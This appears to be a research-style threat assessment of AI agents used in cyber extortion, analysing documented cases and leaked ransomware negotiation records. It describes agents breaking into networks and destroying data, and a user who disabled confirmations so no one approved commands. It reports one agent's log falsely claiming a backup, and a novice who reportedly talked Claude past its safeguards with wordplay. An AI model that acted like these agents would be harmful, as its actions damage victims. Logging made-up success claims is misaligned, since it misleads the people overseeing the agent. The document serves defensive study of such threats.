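# Autonomous extortion by language model agents: assessing the threat

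## How extortion works and where AI could enter

In cyber extortion, an attacker takes control of an organisation's computers or data and demands money. The best-known form uses ransomware, which encrypts the victim's files so that the attacker can charge for the key. Many gangs practise double extortion, in which they also threaten to publish stolen copies of the files, so that even a victim with good backups has a reason to pay. In data-only extortion, the attacker threatens to publish stolen data without encrypting anything.

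People have done most of the work of extortion until now, but a language model agent could take over some of it. A language model is a program that learns from very large amounts of text to produce text. An agent is a language model with tools, such as a web browser or a command line, that let it take a series of actions towards a goal. In autonomous extortion, an agent would profile the victim, set a price, negotiate and collect the money with nobody directing it. Whether any agent can do that, and how much harm it would add to what human gangs already do, both depend on how the crime works today.

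### Who takes part

*Ransomware, extortion and the cyber crime ecosystem*, a 2023 white paper from Britain's National Cyber Security Centre and National Crime Agency, says the most common arrangement is ransomware-as-a-service. A core group writes the ransomware and runs a web portal, often with a chat system for negotiations and a leak site, where the gang names victims and publishes their data. An affiliate breaks into the victim's network, uses the core group's tools and keeps most of the ransom. The core group's cut was about 45% until competition between services pushed it down. The group behind Conti instead paid most of its operators a salary plus commission. Small-time criminals can also buy the code themselves, and one seller listed the source code of the Dharma ransomware for $2,000.

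Specialists supply the other parts of an attack. Initial access brokers obtain stolen logins in bulk, check which ones open company networks and resell those for thousands of dollars. Others send the phishing emails, hide malware from antivirus software or launder the proceeds. A criminal can therefore buy nearly every part of an attack, and beginners can enter the market. In *Inside LockBit*, Castaño, Patsakis and colleagues (2025) analysed a leaked database from the management panel of LockBit, a large ransomware service, and found 75 user accounts, 62 of them labelled "newbie".

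The victim's managers decide whether to pay, usually with help. A lawyer works out whom the victim must notify and what fines or lawsuits it may face even if it pays. An insurer may cover part of the loss. An incident-response negotiator deals with the attacker on the victim's behalf. In *Ransomware and Cyber Threat Insights Q2 2026* (2026), the security company GuidePoint Security urges organisations to leave negotiation to trained professionals, partly because individual criminals "may act erratically". An AI negotiating for the attacker would often be bargaining with a professional.

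### The seven stages of an attack

1. Access requires a working way into the victim's systems, such as a stolen password, an unpatched device or an employee whom the attacker can trick.
2. Theft or encryption requires moving through the network for long enough to copy the valuable files, lock them, or both.
3. Profiling requires working out who the victim is, what it earns and which of its files would do most damage in public.
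4. Setting the demand requires an estimate of the victim's willingness to pay, meaning the most it would pay instead of bearing the threatened loss.
5. Negotiation requires answering the victim, keeping the threat credible and deciding when to lower the price.
6. Collection requires receiving the money, nearly always in cryptocurrency, and turning it into something the criminals can spend.
7. Keeping or breaking the promise requires supplying a key that works, or choosing whether to delete the stolen data.

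These steps do not always happen in the order listed. According to the NCSC and NCA, most criminals gather access wherever they can get it and then look for victims worth pursuing, rather than choosing a company first. Brokers look up a company's size and value before they sell the login, so a rough profile often exists before anyone steals a file. The attacker can build a more detailed profile only after stealing the company's documents.

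Collecting a ransom requires other people, or at least their services. A launderer may split the payment into smaller transactions and pass it through several exchanges, some of them complicit. Castaño and colleagues traced 19 Bitcoin addresses from the LockBit leak and found that a small part of the ransom went straight to long-lived addresses, presumably the core group's. The rest ended up in two very large collecting addresses that appear to belong to exchanges.

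The two kinds of extortion differ sharply in the last stage. A victim considering buying a decryption key can test it first, and LockBit's standard chat message invited victims to send a few files for trial decryption, but a victim who pays a gang to delete stolen data cannot verify the deletion. After police broke into LockBit's operation in February 2024, they discovered that the gang had kept data it had promised to delete. *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026), by Coveware, a company that handles extortion cases for victims, treats this as refuting many professionals' advice that a gang with a financial interest in its reputation would honour the deal. *Global Incident Response Report 2026* (2026), by Unit 42, the incident-response arm of the security company Palo Alto Networks, gives a more favourable picture, reporting that attackers in Unit 42's 2025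 cases kept 68% of the promises they made. That count includes data that attackers "allegedly" deleted, so the true figure could be a good deal lower.

### From encryption to data-only extortion

Data-only extortion was fairly new in 2020 and 2021, according to Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026). In early 2021, the CL0P gang began using it against many companies at once, stealing their data through a flaw in software they all used. The gang had run five such campaigns by the end of 2025.

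The share of Unit 42's extortion cases that involved no encryption rose from 8% in 2024 to 22% in 2025. Neither data theft (60%, then 57%) nor harassment of staff or customers (13%, then 10%) became more common, so gangs were mostly dropping encryption without adding anything in its place. Unit 42's later article, *Out of the Crypt* (2026), cites two other counts that show a similar trend. Google saw data-theft extortion grow from about 2% of incidents in 2020 to 15% in 2025. Resilience, a cyber-insurance company, saw extortion-only incidents rise from 49% in the first half of 2025 to 65% in the second.

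Sophos' *The State of Ransomware 2026* (2026) found the opposite. The security company commissioned a survey of 2,158 IT and security leaders whose organisations had suffered a ransomware attack in the previous year. Attackers had encrypted data in 56% of these attacks, up from 50% in the 2025 edition, and extortion without encryption had fallen from 6% to 2%.

These figures probably conflict partly because they count different victims. Sophos polled organisations "hit by ransomware", and a company that lost data but never saw a locked file may not describe itself that way. The poll also covers attacks that defenders stopped in time, while Unit 42 sees only victims whose security staff have called for help. Published shares range from 2% to 65%, so nobody has a dependable figure for the whole market. The responders' caseloads do support the view that data-only extortion has become an ordinary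 form of the crime, and the 2026 cases fit this. In the second quarter, attackers took data out of the network in 76% of Coveware's cases, while encryption and other disruption were less common. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) describes a "decisive shift" in the third quarter towards extortion over stolen data alone.

Gangs have moved away from encryption mostly because it requires them to maintain software and manage keys, and it creates activity that security tools can detect. GuidePoint Security also judges that it adds little leverage against a victim with good backups. Unit 42 likewise cites better backups, along with security software that interrupts encryption, faster data theft, and privacy rules whose fines and lawsuits can frighten a company more than downtime does. But the shift could reverse. Most victims now refuse to pay to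 keep stolen data from being released, and Coveware thinks some groups may return to "simpler impact tactics", meaning encryption and other disruption.

The change both helps and hinders an AI attacker. It removes a delicate technical step and makes extortion depend more on reading documents, judging what would embarrass their owner and writing about it persuasively, which language models do well. But it also means the attacker can offer only an unverifiable promise in return for payment, and a newly created agent has no record of keeping promises.

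### Grading how much the AI does

A threat model is a statement of who could cause a harm, by what steps, with what resources, and what would stop them. For AI-run extortion the steps are the seven stages, and the threat model has to specify at which of them a machine has replaced a person. The autonomy grades used for this purpose are this reference's own, not an industry standard:

- Grade 0: a human does it.
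- Grade 1: AI assists.
- Grade 2: AI acts and a human decides.
- Grade 3: AI decides and acts.

Take an invented case in which two people extort a regional accountancy firm.

| Stage | What happens | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Access | One of the pair buys a working login from a broker | 0 |
| Theft or encryption | An agent searches the file server and copies the folders that a human approves | 2 |
| Profiling | The agent reads the files and chooses, with no review, which ones to build the threat on | 3 |
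| Setting the demand | The agent suggests a range and a human picks the figure | 1 |
| Negotiation | The agent writes each reply and sends it once a human agrees | 2 |
| Collection | A human receives the payment and hires a launderer | 0 |
| Keeping or breaking the promise | A human promises deletion and keeps a copy | 0 |

If both people walked away, the attack would never start, and it could not bring in any money if it did. A news story could still truthfully report that an AI had decided on its own what to threaten the firm with. Each stage keeps its own grade because an average (here a little over 1) would hide this difference. Real attacks can also combine human and agent work. *3AM Hits European Schools*, Baciu's November 2026 investigation for the security company Bitdefender, describes one example.

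Grades 2 and 3 are the hardest to tell apart. A human who approves every message without reading it is no longer making the decisions, so the stage belongs at grade 3. But outsiders rarely see the approval, and evidence from the victim's side of a chat often fits several grades. In one case, Unit 42's negotiators noticed that the attacker's replies were oddly uniform in tone, grammar and speed. They thought this was consistent with either AI assistance or prepared templates, and a person pasting from a template would be grade 0.

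### Three claims of different strength

People who warn about AI extortion can mean different things. The weakest claim, the helper claim, is that AI helps a gang negotiate. The one-person claim is that AI lets one person do a gang's work. The whole-business claim is that AI runs the entire operation, from finding victims to banking the money, after someone has set it up.

The claim that AI helps human extortionists already has decent support. GuidePoint Security watched a gang explain to a victim, step by step, how the victim's databases linked customers' identities. Its analysts reasonably inferred that a language model had probably done the analysis, because the gang had shown no such skill before and had too little time to do it by hand.

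The one-person claim is about uplift, the difference between what an attacker achieves with AI and what the same attacker would achieve without it. A lone criminal can already rent ransomware, buy a login and pay a launderer, so AI adds only what it does better or more cheaply than that market. It is most likely to save labour. Unit 42 points out that even partial automation lets one operator keep more negotiations going at once. AI may also supply know-how. In one of Unit 42's cases, an unskilled attacker had stolen sensitive data but had no plan for using it. A language model wrote an extortion script with deadlines and pressure tactics, which the attacker read word for word on video, in bed and visibly drunk. The script made the attacker sound like a gang, but writing it is only part of the work a gang does.

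Evidence for the helper claim gives little support to the whole-business claim. It covers only one or two stages of an attack, and skill at those may not carry over to the others. A model that writes fluently may still be unable to open an account at a complicit exchange. The evidence also comes from work that a human could check. If a criminal discards the model's bad drafts, the victim sees only the good ones and cannot tell how often the model would have failed alone. Errors also accumulate over a full attack. If an agent could complete each stage unaided 90% of the time, and failures at different stages were independent, it would complete all seven stages about 48% of the time (0.9⁷). At 80% per stage, it would complete all seven about 21% of the time.

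Extortion can be profitable even when most attempts fail, so this arithmetic is less reassuring than it looks. Human gangs also get nothing from most of their victims, and an agent whose failed attempts cost little can try other targets. Such an agent might make money at a success rate that no legitimate company would accept. But it would still have to complete the whole chain sometimes, with no person involved at any step.

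Reports of "end-to-end" AI attacks do not necessarily describe workable extortion. Constantin (2026), in *AI agent ran a full ransomware attack solo, Sysdig says*, covered a case billed as the first ransomware attack that an AI agent had planned and executed with no human directing it. Cawley (2026) reported in *Experts warn of the 'first documented case of agentic ransomware'* that the same attack lost the data it had encrypted. The agent may well have run the attack alone, but the victim could not have recovered the data by paying.

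## What the AI did in documented attacks

AI agents have done much of the technical work in at least four extortion operations, but the evidence from those four does not show an agent bargaining with a victim or receiving a ransom.

GTG-2002 is Anthropic's label for a criminal who used Claude, the company's AI model, to steal data from many organisations in 2025. JADEPUFFER, the attacker in the case that Constantin and Cawley covered, attacked in June 2026 and returned in July with better software. Aur0ra is a ransomware gang that used agents to move through its victims' networks. An affiliate of 3AM, another ransomware gang, attacked British schools with a mixture of human and machine work.

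| Stage | GTG-2002 | JADEPUFFER, June | JADEPUFFER, July | Aur0ra | 3AM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | 2–3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0–2 |
| Theft or encryption | 2–3 | 3 | 2–3 | 2 for moving through the network, 0 for encryption | 0–2 |
| Profiling | 2–3 | 3, but only for ranking databases | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Setting the demand | 1–3 | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
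| Negotiation | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Collection | not reported | 0–3, and unworkable | not reported | not reported | not reported |
| Keeping or breaking the promise | not reported | 3, and impossible to keep | not reported | not reported | not reported |

A range means the evidence fits more than one grade. "Not reported" means the AI's part in a stage is unreported, although some of those stages certainly took place. Each grade covers only the decisions within one stage, so a human who picks the target lowers the grade for access but not for later stages.

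The lower half of the table is nearly empty partly because investigators recover commands, code and session logs. These record what happened inside a network, but negotiations usually take place by email or in a private chat.

### GTG-2002

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) gives the fullest public account of an AI being used in the extortion itself. One criminal used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, in a campaign that may have affected at least 17 organisations in about a month, including government bodies, healthcare providers, emergency services and religious institutions. Claude Code scanned thousands of remote-access devices for weaknesses, collected passwords and copied files. The criminal used data-only extortion, threatening to release the stolen files rather than encrypting the victims' systems.

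Anthropic's reconstruction of a session shows that the user had turned off Claude Code's usual confirmations, so nobody was approving each command. This suggests grade 3. But Anthropic also describes Claude as giving "real-time assistance" during live break-ins, which sounds more like a person using a very capable tool.

Claude then read the stolen financial records and used them to work out how much to demand. It wrote ransom notes that quoted the victim's figures. It also drew up "profit plans" that compared extorting the organisation, selling its data, and extorting the individuals whose details were in the files. Anthropic concludes that the AI was making "both tactical and strategic decisions". But someone still has to decide whether to follow a plan's recommendation, and Anthropic does not establish how often the criminal overruled one or changed a figure. The demand stage deserves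 a 1 if the criminal treated the figures as suggestions and a 3 if the criminal sent them out unread.

The demands ranged from $75,000 to $500,000 in Bitcoin, although Anthropic's summary of the same case puts some above $500,000. Anthropic doesn't report any payments or bargaining, but either could have happened without its knowledge. The notes gave each victim an email address, and Anthropic can see what a user types into Claude but generally can't see the user's inbox. A victim's reply could have gone to a human who never showed it to the model. The sample notes Anthropic published are simulations, so they don't show how persuasive the real ones were.

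### JADEPUFFER

*JADEPUFFER* (Clark, 2026), written for the security company Sysdig, is the original account of the June 2026 attack. The agent got in through an old flaw in Langflow, a tool for building AI applications, on a machine exposed to the internet. It searched that machine for passwords and then attacked its real target, a separate database server. It encrypted 1,342 configuration records on that server, deleted the originals along with whole databases, and left a ransom note.

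Clark's main evidence that the agent acted autonomously is how it responded to errors. When a login failed, the agent diagnosed the fault, rewrote its code and sent a working correction 31 seconds later. It sent more than 600 separate pieces of code, many with comments explaining why it had chosen a target or a step. Human attackers seldom write such comments in code they will use once. The agent also acted on ordinary written text that someone had planted on the first machine. The planted text suggests that this Langflow machine was a decoy for observing attackers, which would explain how Sysdig saw so much, although Clark describes the database server as a production system.

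The intrusion was impressive, but the extortion attempt was hopeless. The agent printed its random encryption key once and never stored or sent it, so the records were permanently lost. The note that Clark reproduces doesn't include a ransom amount.

The Bitcoin address in the note is the standard example in Bitcoin's developer documentation. It is also an active wallet that has received about 46 bitcoin over 737 transactions, and every deposit has been moved to other accounts. Clark leaves open whether the model repeated an address from its training data or the operator controls the wallet. Trend Micro's *The Signs Were There* treats the first explanation as settled, and that explanation is much more likely. People can't choose a Bitcoin address at will, so the operator could control this one only by being the person who already owned it. A victim who paid would probably have sent the money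 to someone unconnected to the attack.

The agent's account of its own work was also unreliable. It wrote in a code comment that it had already backed up the databases to an outside server before deleting them. Clark found no evidence that any data went there, and Trend Micro thinks the model invented the server. Clark later told a reporter that a person had provided a staging server for stolen data, so the server may have been real even if no data was backed up to it. An agent's log can therefore mislead investigators with false claims of success, and a company that believes such a claim could pay to suppress data the attacker never had.

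JADEPUFFER returned to the same Langflow machine within weeks. *JADEPUFFER evolves* (Clark, 2026) reports that the attacker now had a purpose-built encryption program, ENCFORGE, which targets about 180 file types, including trained AI models. When the first attempt to deliver ENCFORGE failed, the agent wrote and revised six scripts in under five and a half minutes until it found a workaround.

ENCFORGE corrects the June attack's worst mistake. It encrypts the files with a new key, then encrypts that key with a public key built into the program. Whoever holds the matching private key can decrypt the files, so the operator would be able to sell victims their recovery. The ransom note gives an email address for payment instructions, which avoids the problem of the Bitcoin address. The program cannot copy files out, and Clark saw no data theft, leak site or payment portal.

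Clark does not establish whether a person or a model wrote ENCFORGE, so this may not be a case of an agent learning from failure. It is also unclear who would have answered the email. The 48-hour reply time promised in the note is weak evidence that a person would have, since software can answer in seconds. If the Langflow machine was a decoy, the July attack may have had no real victim.

### Was JADEPUFFER fully autonomous?

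Clark described the June attack as the first documented case of "agentic ransomware" and as an extortion operation that a language model drove from end to end. Trend Micro's analysts went further, writing that in ransomware attacks someone had always picked the target and obtained access, but that in this case "no one did".

Clark's later comments contradict that. CyberScoop's *Sysdig clocks first documented case of agentic ransomware* quotes Clark as saying that a human set up the operation, supplied its servers and chose the victim. The agent also logged in to the database with an administrator's password that it had not found on the victim's systems. Clark's original report listed the password's origin as unknown, but CyberScoop inferred that a person had obtained it in an earlier break-in. *The “first” fully agentic ransomware is here, but we aren’t panicking (yet)* (Scholes, 2026) reports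 a similar objection from Aaron Walton of the security company Expel, who argues that a human still directed the model and that the lost key and missing payment address suggest this person was unskilled.

The least important of these objections is that a human supplied the servers. Any automated business needs somebody to rent the computers at the start, and the whole-business claim allows for that.

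The choice of victim matters more, because extortion requires finding victims. If a person has to select each target and find a password for it, that person's time limits the number of attacks. This limit applied in one attack but may not apply to agents in general, since in GTG-2002 Claude Code searched for vulnerable organisations by the thousand.

JADEPUFFER's agent was close to autonomous between the break-in and the ransom note, so "first autonomous ransomware intrusion" would be a fair description of what Sysdig saw. Calling the June attack extortion is harder to justify, because extortion also requires a way to be paid and something to offer in return, and the attack had neither. Even the claim about the intrusion is uncertain, since Sysdig never saw the operator's instructions to the agent. A short goal and a detailed plan could have left much the same traces on the victim's server.

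### Aur0ra and 3AM

Aur0ra's victims did pay. Its agents worked in the middle of the attack, and people handled the steps on either side.

Sophos recovered traces of the gang's work with Cursor, an AI coding assistant, in late August 2026. Markovic (2026) reports in *Ransomware gang talked AI agents into doing much of its dirty work* that the attackers gave the agents stolen logins, a route into a network and an objective. The agents mapped the network, searched for more passwords and tried to gain administrator access with little further direction. Three of the organisations where the agents succeeded later appeared on Aur0ra's leak site. People controlled the initial break-in and the launch of the ransomware.

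OODA Loop's *Ransomware Operator Ran Cursor Agent Inside Ten Victim Networks* describes six weeks of session logs, analysed by the security company Gambit Security, that cover ten target organisations in April and May 2026. The operator gave the agent more direction at some times than at others. Sometimes the operator only asked a question, such as what rights a particular user had, as Infosecurity Magazine's *Threat Actors Abuse Cursor Agent AI to Assist Ransomware Operations* explains. At other times the operator named the tool to use or told the agent to follow an earlier plan, which is grade 2 work.

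The evidence of payment comes from the security company CloudSEK (2026), which examined an affiliate's exposed files. Its researchers used a key in the gang's encryption program to read a finished negotiation, which had an opening demand, a deadline and a settlement. They traced the resulting payment with the blockchain-analysis company TRM Labs, which identified two confirmed payments by Aur0ra victims and two more that looked like payments by others. CloudSEK reports that the affiliate used Cursor to plan attacks, and describes no AI role in the bargaining. The payments show that a gang which uses AI can collect ransoms, but not that AI collected them or that the gang would have earned less without it.

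In CloudSEK's payment data, the two parties split each traced payment differently, from 21/79 to 46/54. CloudSEK's informants explained that affiliates negotiate their cut for each victim. An agent that relied on a ransomware service would have to bargain with the service as well as with the victim, and the service might cheat it.

In the 3AM case, Baciu had to infer the AI's presence from timing and mistakes. The attacker broke into a UK school, then linked separate school networks to reach others. When a command failed, the next attempt came 40 to 101 seconds later, and a complete rewrite took no longer than a small edit, while moving on to a new task took minutes. One command to the backup software also used a connection and login method that did not match the manufacturer's manual, the kind of error a model makes when it writes from memory.

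Baciu thinks a person chose each new step and a model handled the retries, which would be grade 2. But Bitdefender's investigators never had access to the attacker's computer, so they can't rule out that a person copied commands between a chatbot and the victim's network, which would be grade 1. The table's range starts at 0 because parts of the attack looked like ordinary human work.

### A laboratory prototype

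PromptLock had no victims, although it often appears in lists of AI ransomware attacks. Researchers at New York University built it under the name Ransomware 3.0, and Trend Micro notes that it was an academic proof of concept. The security company ESET reported it in August 2025 as AI-powered ransomware.

Researchers built Ransomware 3.0 to test whether a language model could direct ransomware while it was running. Ordinary ransomware arrives with its malicious code already written. Ransomware 3.0 carried written instructions for a model, which produced code to suit the infected machine. The ransomware looked through the files, picked out sensitive ones, chose what to do with them and wrote a ransom note that referred to what it had found. The researchers tried it in settings that represented a personal computer, a company server and an industrial device, and scored each phase separately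 for whether the code worked and the output made sense.

The experiment began with the program already on the machine and ended with the ransom note, so it didn't test breaking in or anything that happens after a victim reads the demand. On the scale used here, it reached grade 3 for encryption and profiling under laboratory conditions. It is good evidence that a model can connect those two stages without help, but it doesn't show whether anyone would pay.

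### Break-ins are not ransoms

Reports of AI-run hacking usually count break-ins. Fadilpašić (2026), in *A newbie hacker used "vague, low-skill prompts" in Claude and Codex*, describes a novice who got into 14 companies with Claude and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. The agents did the routine work, and the hacker left "a few gaping holes" in the operation. CHIP Online's *Yapay zeka sağ olsun* (2026) identifies the hacker as a young Ethiopian with no technical knowledge who tricked Claude with simple wordplay. Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (October 2026) describes a Chinese-speaking hacker who broke into websites belonging to more than 100 companies in a couple of weeks.

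These cases support the one-person claim for the first stage or two of an attack but provide little evidence about the later stages. CHIP Online calls the Ethiopian's campaign a million-dollar attack, but that figure could refer to damage, the supposed value of the data or a hoped-for ransom rather than money the attacker received.

CloudSEK found that the Aur0ra affiliate had compromised more than 20 organisations and gained deep or interactive access to 17. Four later appeared on the leak site, so counting break-ins makes the campaign look at least five times as large as counting public threats does. Neither figure shows how many victims paid, because a victim who pays early may never appear on the site, and the two confirmed payments are attributed to the gang as a whole and not necessarily to this affiliate. Similarly, Anthropic reports that the GTG-2002 campaign may have affected at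 least 17 organisations but does not say how many received a demand.

Agents can do better at crimes that don't need the victim's cooperation. *AI Agents Are Hacking Online Retailers for $25 a Company* (Sela, 2026), written for Gambit Security, reconstructs a campaign in which one operator's three sets of agents attacked online shops almost entirely unattended. Between 10 and 15 September 2026, the agents started 105 attacks and compromised at least 27 companies, at about $25 per company. The operator took at least 600,000 unexpired card records from two of those companies. A card thief still needs a buyer, but criminals already trade stolen cards. An extortionist can sell a promise of silence only to the victim, who may refuse to pay.

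This contrast suggests that agents' limited abilities may not be the only reason for the empty cells in the table. Someone with a capable hacking agent may prefer to steal things they can sell without negotiating.

Sela also found that the agents' clean-up routines had destroyed some victims' data. This would matter more in extortion than in card theft, because an extortionist who destroyed data after promising to restore the victim's systems would have broken that promise.

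### What 832 banned accounts can show

Case studies can't show how common any of this is. The largest relevant dataset is in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026), which covers 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The researchers classified each user's activity with Claude using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' methods, and gave each user a risk score from 0 to 100.

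In the first half of the year, 33% of the users scored medium risk or higher. In the second half, 56% did.

The score adds points for the attacker's profile, the model's contribution and the actual or possible harm. The researchers added these instead of multiplying them so that a missing element would not reduce the total to zero. Someone who builds working malware and never uses it can therefore still score highly. The researchers say the scores don't predict whether an attack will succeed, so the rise from 33% to 56% is not a rise in successful attacks or ransoms. They also say better detection may account for part of it. But they note that users were asking for more help inside networks, including 8.9% more searches for user accounts, which a change in the scoring alone would not produce.

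Very little of the recorded activity came at the end of an attack. "Impact", the category that includes encrypting and destroying data, made up 2.8% of the 13,873 observations, or roughly 390. Stealing data from the network made up another 2.8%, and moving from one machine to another 0.7%. Because these are shares of actions, they can understate how many attackers reached the final stages. If an attacker asks for help with 30 pieces of preparation and one piece of encryption, only about 3% of those actions count as "impact", but the attacker may still have locked a company out of its data. Counted by person, 22.5% of those in the study used models in the "privilege escalation and impact stages".

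The catalogue also cannot measure autonomy. It has entries for techniques such as stealing passwords, but none for an agent that links them together and decides what to do next. The most dangerous user Anthropic had seen, a spy who scored the full 100, used 30 techniques, about as many as each of dozens of medium-risk users did. That user stood out because the agent ran so much of the operation by itself. An extortion attack at grade 3 throughout could look much the same in these data as one in which a human made every decision.

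The sample is also unrepresentative of criminals. It includes only attackers who used Claude, came to Anthropic's attention, and left enough detail for the researchers to classify. It leaves out criminals who ran open-weight models on their own computers and those who hid their purpose well. These omissions could make AI crime look rarer or clumsier than it is. The need for detail may have the opposite effect, since people who used Claude heavily left more to classify. Nobody can correct for these effects without knowing how many attackers each condition excluded.

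The Aur0ra investigation gives a reason to think that the later stages are undercounted. Markovic reports that Sophos found the gang had used Anthropic's models almost exclusively at first and then added models from other companies, possibly because it was moving from building tools to attacking networks. Anthropic would have seen the preparation for those attacks but missed some of the attacks. If other criminals change models at the same point, the 832 accounts show little late-stage activity partly because attackers had moved to other companies' models.

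## What leaked ransom negotiations show about the work

Investigators of AI-run attacks have seen almost none of the bargaining, so the best evidence of what an AI negotiator would have to do comes from the leaked records of human gangs. Leakers have published records from at least five gangs since 2022. These show what negotiators spend their time on and when they have to ask a colleague for help. They can't show how well an agent would do the job, because people did nearly all of the negotiating.

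### What the leaks contain

| Gang | Period covered | Main contents |
|---|---|---|
| Conti | June 2020 to February 2022 | Internal messages (counts differ widely) |
| Black Basta | September 2023 to September 2024 | 196,045 internal messages |
| LockBit | December 2024 to April 2025 | 4,423 messages in chats with 208 victims |
| The Gentlemen | November 2025 to April 2026 | 3,366 internal messages, with screenshots of a negotiation |
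| Luna Moth | August 2025 to September 2026 | About 5,700 messages, mostly in Russian |

Only the LockBit leak contains a large set of chats between attackers and victims. In the other four, gang members mostly talk to each other. These internal chats are less useful for following a negotiation from start to finish, but they sometimes reveal things an attacker would hide from a victim, such as who controls the price.

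The Conti archive leaked in February 2022, after the gang's leaders pledged support for Russia in its war against Ukraine. *From Conti to The Gentlemen* (Cardiet, 2026) describes the gang as resembling a medium-sized company, with about 100 people on its payroll. It puts the archive at roughly 60,000 messages in one place and more than 200,000 in another, so any rate calculated from it would be unreliable.

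An anonymous leaker posted Black Basta's chats in February 2025, supposedly to punish the gang for attacking Russian banks. Communications of the ACM's *Internal Chat Logs of Ransomware Group Leaked* reports that analysts at the intelligence company Intel 471 could not confirm those attacks. The leaker also accused some members of taking ransoms without supplying working decryption tools. The chats mention trouble with encryption, but a leaker in a dispute with the gang had reason to exaggerate it.

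The Gentlemen appeared in mid-2025 and quickly became one of the most active ransomware gangs. Its chats leaked in May 2026, and its administrator blamed a break-in at a hosting company. Luna Moth, also called Silent Ransom Group, practises data-only extortion against American law firms. An unidentified source posted its chats in October 2026. Martin (2026), in *Leaked chats show Russian extortion gang sending ‘agents’ into US law firms*, found that these chats mixed records of apparently real extortion with abandoned plans, boasting and violent fantasies. The blockchain-analysis company Chainalysis tied cryptocurrency addresses in the archive to known extortions by the gang, but would not vouch for everything else in it.

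That caution applies to the most striking number in the Luna Moth files. *Silent Ransom Group Allegedly Extorted $207 Million Without Encrypting Files* (Paganini, 2026) reports that 27 law firms paid the gang $207 million in six months, an average of about $7.7 million each. In *Luna Moth Files*, the forum user nuke traces the total to the gang's own list of paying victims and notes that nobody has independently verified it. The message count in the table also comes from nuke, so it is a weak figure.

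In 2021, Hack and Wu, two analysts at the security company Fox-IT, studied more than 700 negotiations from two ransomware operations. The first set had 681 negotiations from 2019, when gangs had less experience, and 116 of the victims (17%) paid an average of about $400,000. The second set came from a gang that pursued large companies in late 2020 and early 2021. About 14% of its victims paid, and the average payment was about $2.4 million. Hack and Wu withheld further details of the data to protect their sources, so other researchers can't check how complete it was.

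### How researchers sorted LockBit's messages

In early May 2025, someone broke into LockBit's management panel and posted its database online. Cisco Talos, the security research arm of the networking company Cisco, found that some of the 208 chats held a single unanswered message and others more than 300. Castaño and colleagues analysed 51 of the chats, using only the attackers' messages so that the victims' replies would not obscure the attackers' habits. Their method had six steps:

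1. They removed links and common words from each message and reduced the remaining words to their basic forms.
2. A small language model turned each message into an embedding, a list of numbers that places messages with similar meanings close together.
3. A clustering program sorted the embeddings into groups. They tried between 2 and 100 groups and settled on 24.
4. A larger language model suggested a short label for each group, and the researchers checked the labels by hand. They discarded four groups, which held mixed content, chat settings, messages in Russian, and short replies such as "ok" and "yes".
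5. They treated any silence of more than three hours as the start of a new interaction, which gave them 148 interactions. They then calculated how often a message on one topic led to a message on another.
6. They kept only the top 15% of these transitions. The resulting graph, with nine topics, is what they call LockBit's playbook.

Of the ten largest groups, two were about negotiating prices and a third asked for payment. Four dealt with decryption, including free tests, commands for running the decryption tool, and waiting for the gang's technical team to supply it. The other three were introductions and demands, explanations of how long a solution would take, and threats to destroy or share data. A LockBit negotiator therefore spent a good deal of time helping victims with decryption, as well as negotiating the price.

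The groups overlap heavily. A silhouette score measures how well a clustering program has separated its groups. For each message, it is (b − a) / max(a, b), where a is the average distance to the other messages in the same group and b is the average distance to those in the nearest other group. A score near 1 means clear separation, and a score near 0 means the message could belong to either group. LockBit's messages averaged 0.124, so a typical message was only about 12% closer to its own group than to the next one. Sorting the messages into 26 groups gave the same score, although other measures slightly favoured 24. The topics are a convenient summary, but counting the messages in each would imply more precision than the data support.

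The cleaning step may have made the overlap worse. In one example from Castaño and colleagues, it removed the word "not" from LockBit's statement that it does not click on certain links. The same treatment could make a refusal to lower the ransom look much like an offer to lower it.

The playbook also depends on where the researchers split the conversations. LockBit warned victims in its standard message that replies could take several hours because of time zones, so a three-hour limit must have divided some continuous exchanges. This helps explain why "introduction and demands" leads to no other topic in the final graph. Castaño and colleagues acknowledge the problem and add that many chats began before the period covered by the leak.

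One analysis of the leaked negotiations concludes that LockBit had a de facto playbook it could pass to affiliates. The results support the claim that affiliates kept sending similar messages about similar problems, but it is less clear that they followed a common strategy. The security company Forescout found that affiliates negotiated very differently. One with "verified" status was cooperative with three Asian companies despite a language barrier, while a "newbie" was aggressive towards two American financial institutions. A method that discards rare transitions will make a varied group look more uniform than it is.

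### Routine exchange and technical support

A negotiator's work consists of routine exchange, technical support, bargaining and exceptions that someone with authority must decide. Routine exchange covers greetings, payment instructions, deadline reminders and answers to predictable questions. LockBit already used standard text for some of these messages, which a simple program could send without AI. A language model would reply faster and write fluently in the victim's language. It could also clear up misunderstandings like that of the victims in the LockBit chats who thought a demand for $100,000 in bitcoin meant 100,000 bitcoins.

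Human gangs have started using AI for this work. Ransom-ISAC's *The Gentlemen Ransomware Group* (2026) quotes the gang's administrator, zeta88, telling a colleague that GPT and Claude could play the negotiator and write the text. This is grade 1 and unusually direct support for the claim that AI helps gangs negotiate. Ransom-ISAC infers from the casual tone that the practice was well established, but one remark can't show how often anyone did it or whether it brought in more money. Another member complained that AI gave useless advice, though on a technical problem.

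Even so, the use of AI has changed noticeably since 2022. Cardiet found no mention of AI in the Conti chats. In the Black Basta chats, a negotiator called Tinker used OpenAI's models to collect victims' contact details and automate cold calls.

Technical support begins with proving that the decryption tool works and continues after payment. A language model can easily explain commands, and decrypting a sample file only requires the right key. JADEPUFFER's agent corrected its own errors, so an agent could probably fix ordinary faults too.

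The difficult cases are those where the files can't be recovered. Some LockBit victims complained that decryption had failed, and the affiliates replied that something had blocked the encryption partway through or that the victim had interrupted it. Cisco Talos found victims asking for refunds. An agent could respond politely to these complaints, but conversational skill can't restore files that the encryption ruined.

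Data-only extortion removes most of this work, since the victim needs no decryption tool. The shift away from encryption has therefore removed some of the least predictable parts of the negotiator's job. Instead, the attacker has to prove the theft. In the negotiation leaked from The Gentlemen, the victim's representative asked for proof that the gang had taken the data before discussing payment for its deletion. An agent holding the stolen files could easily produce samples.

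### Bargaining

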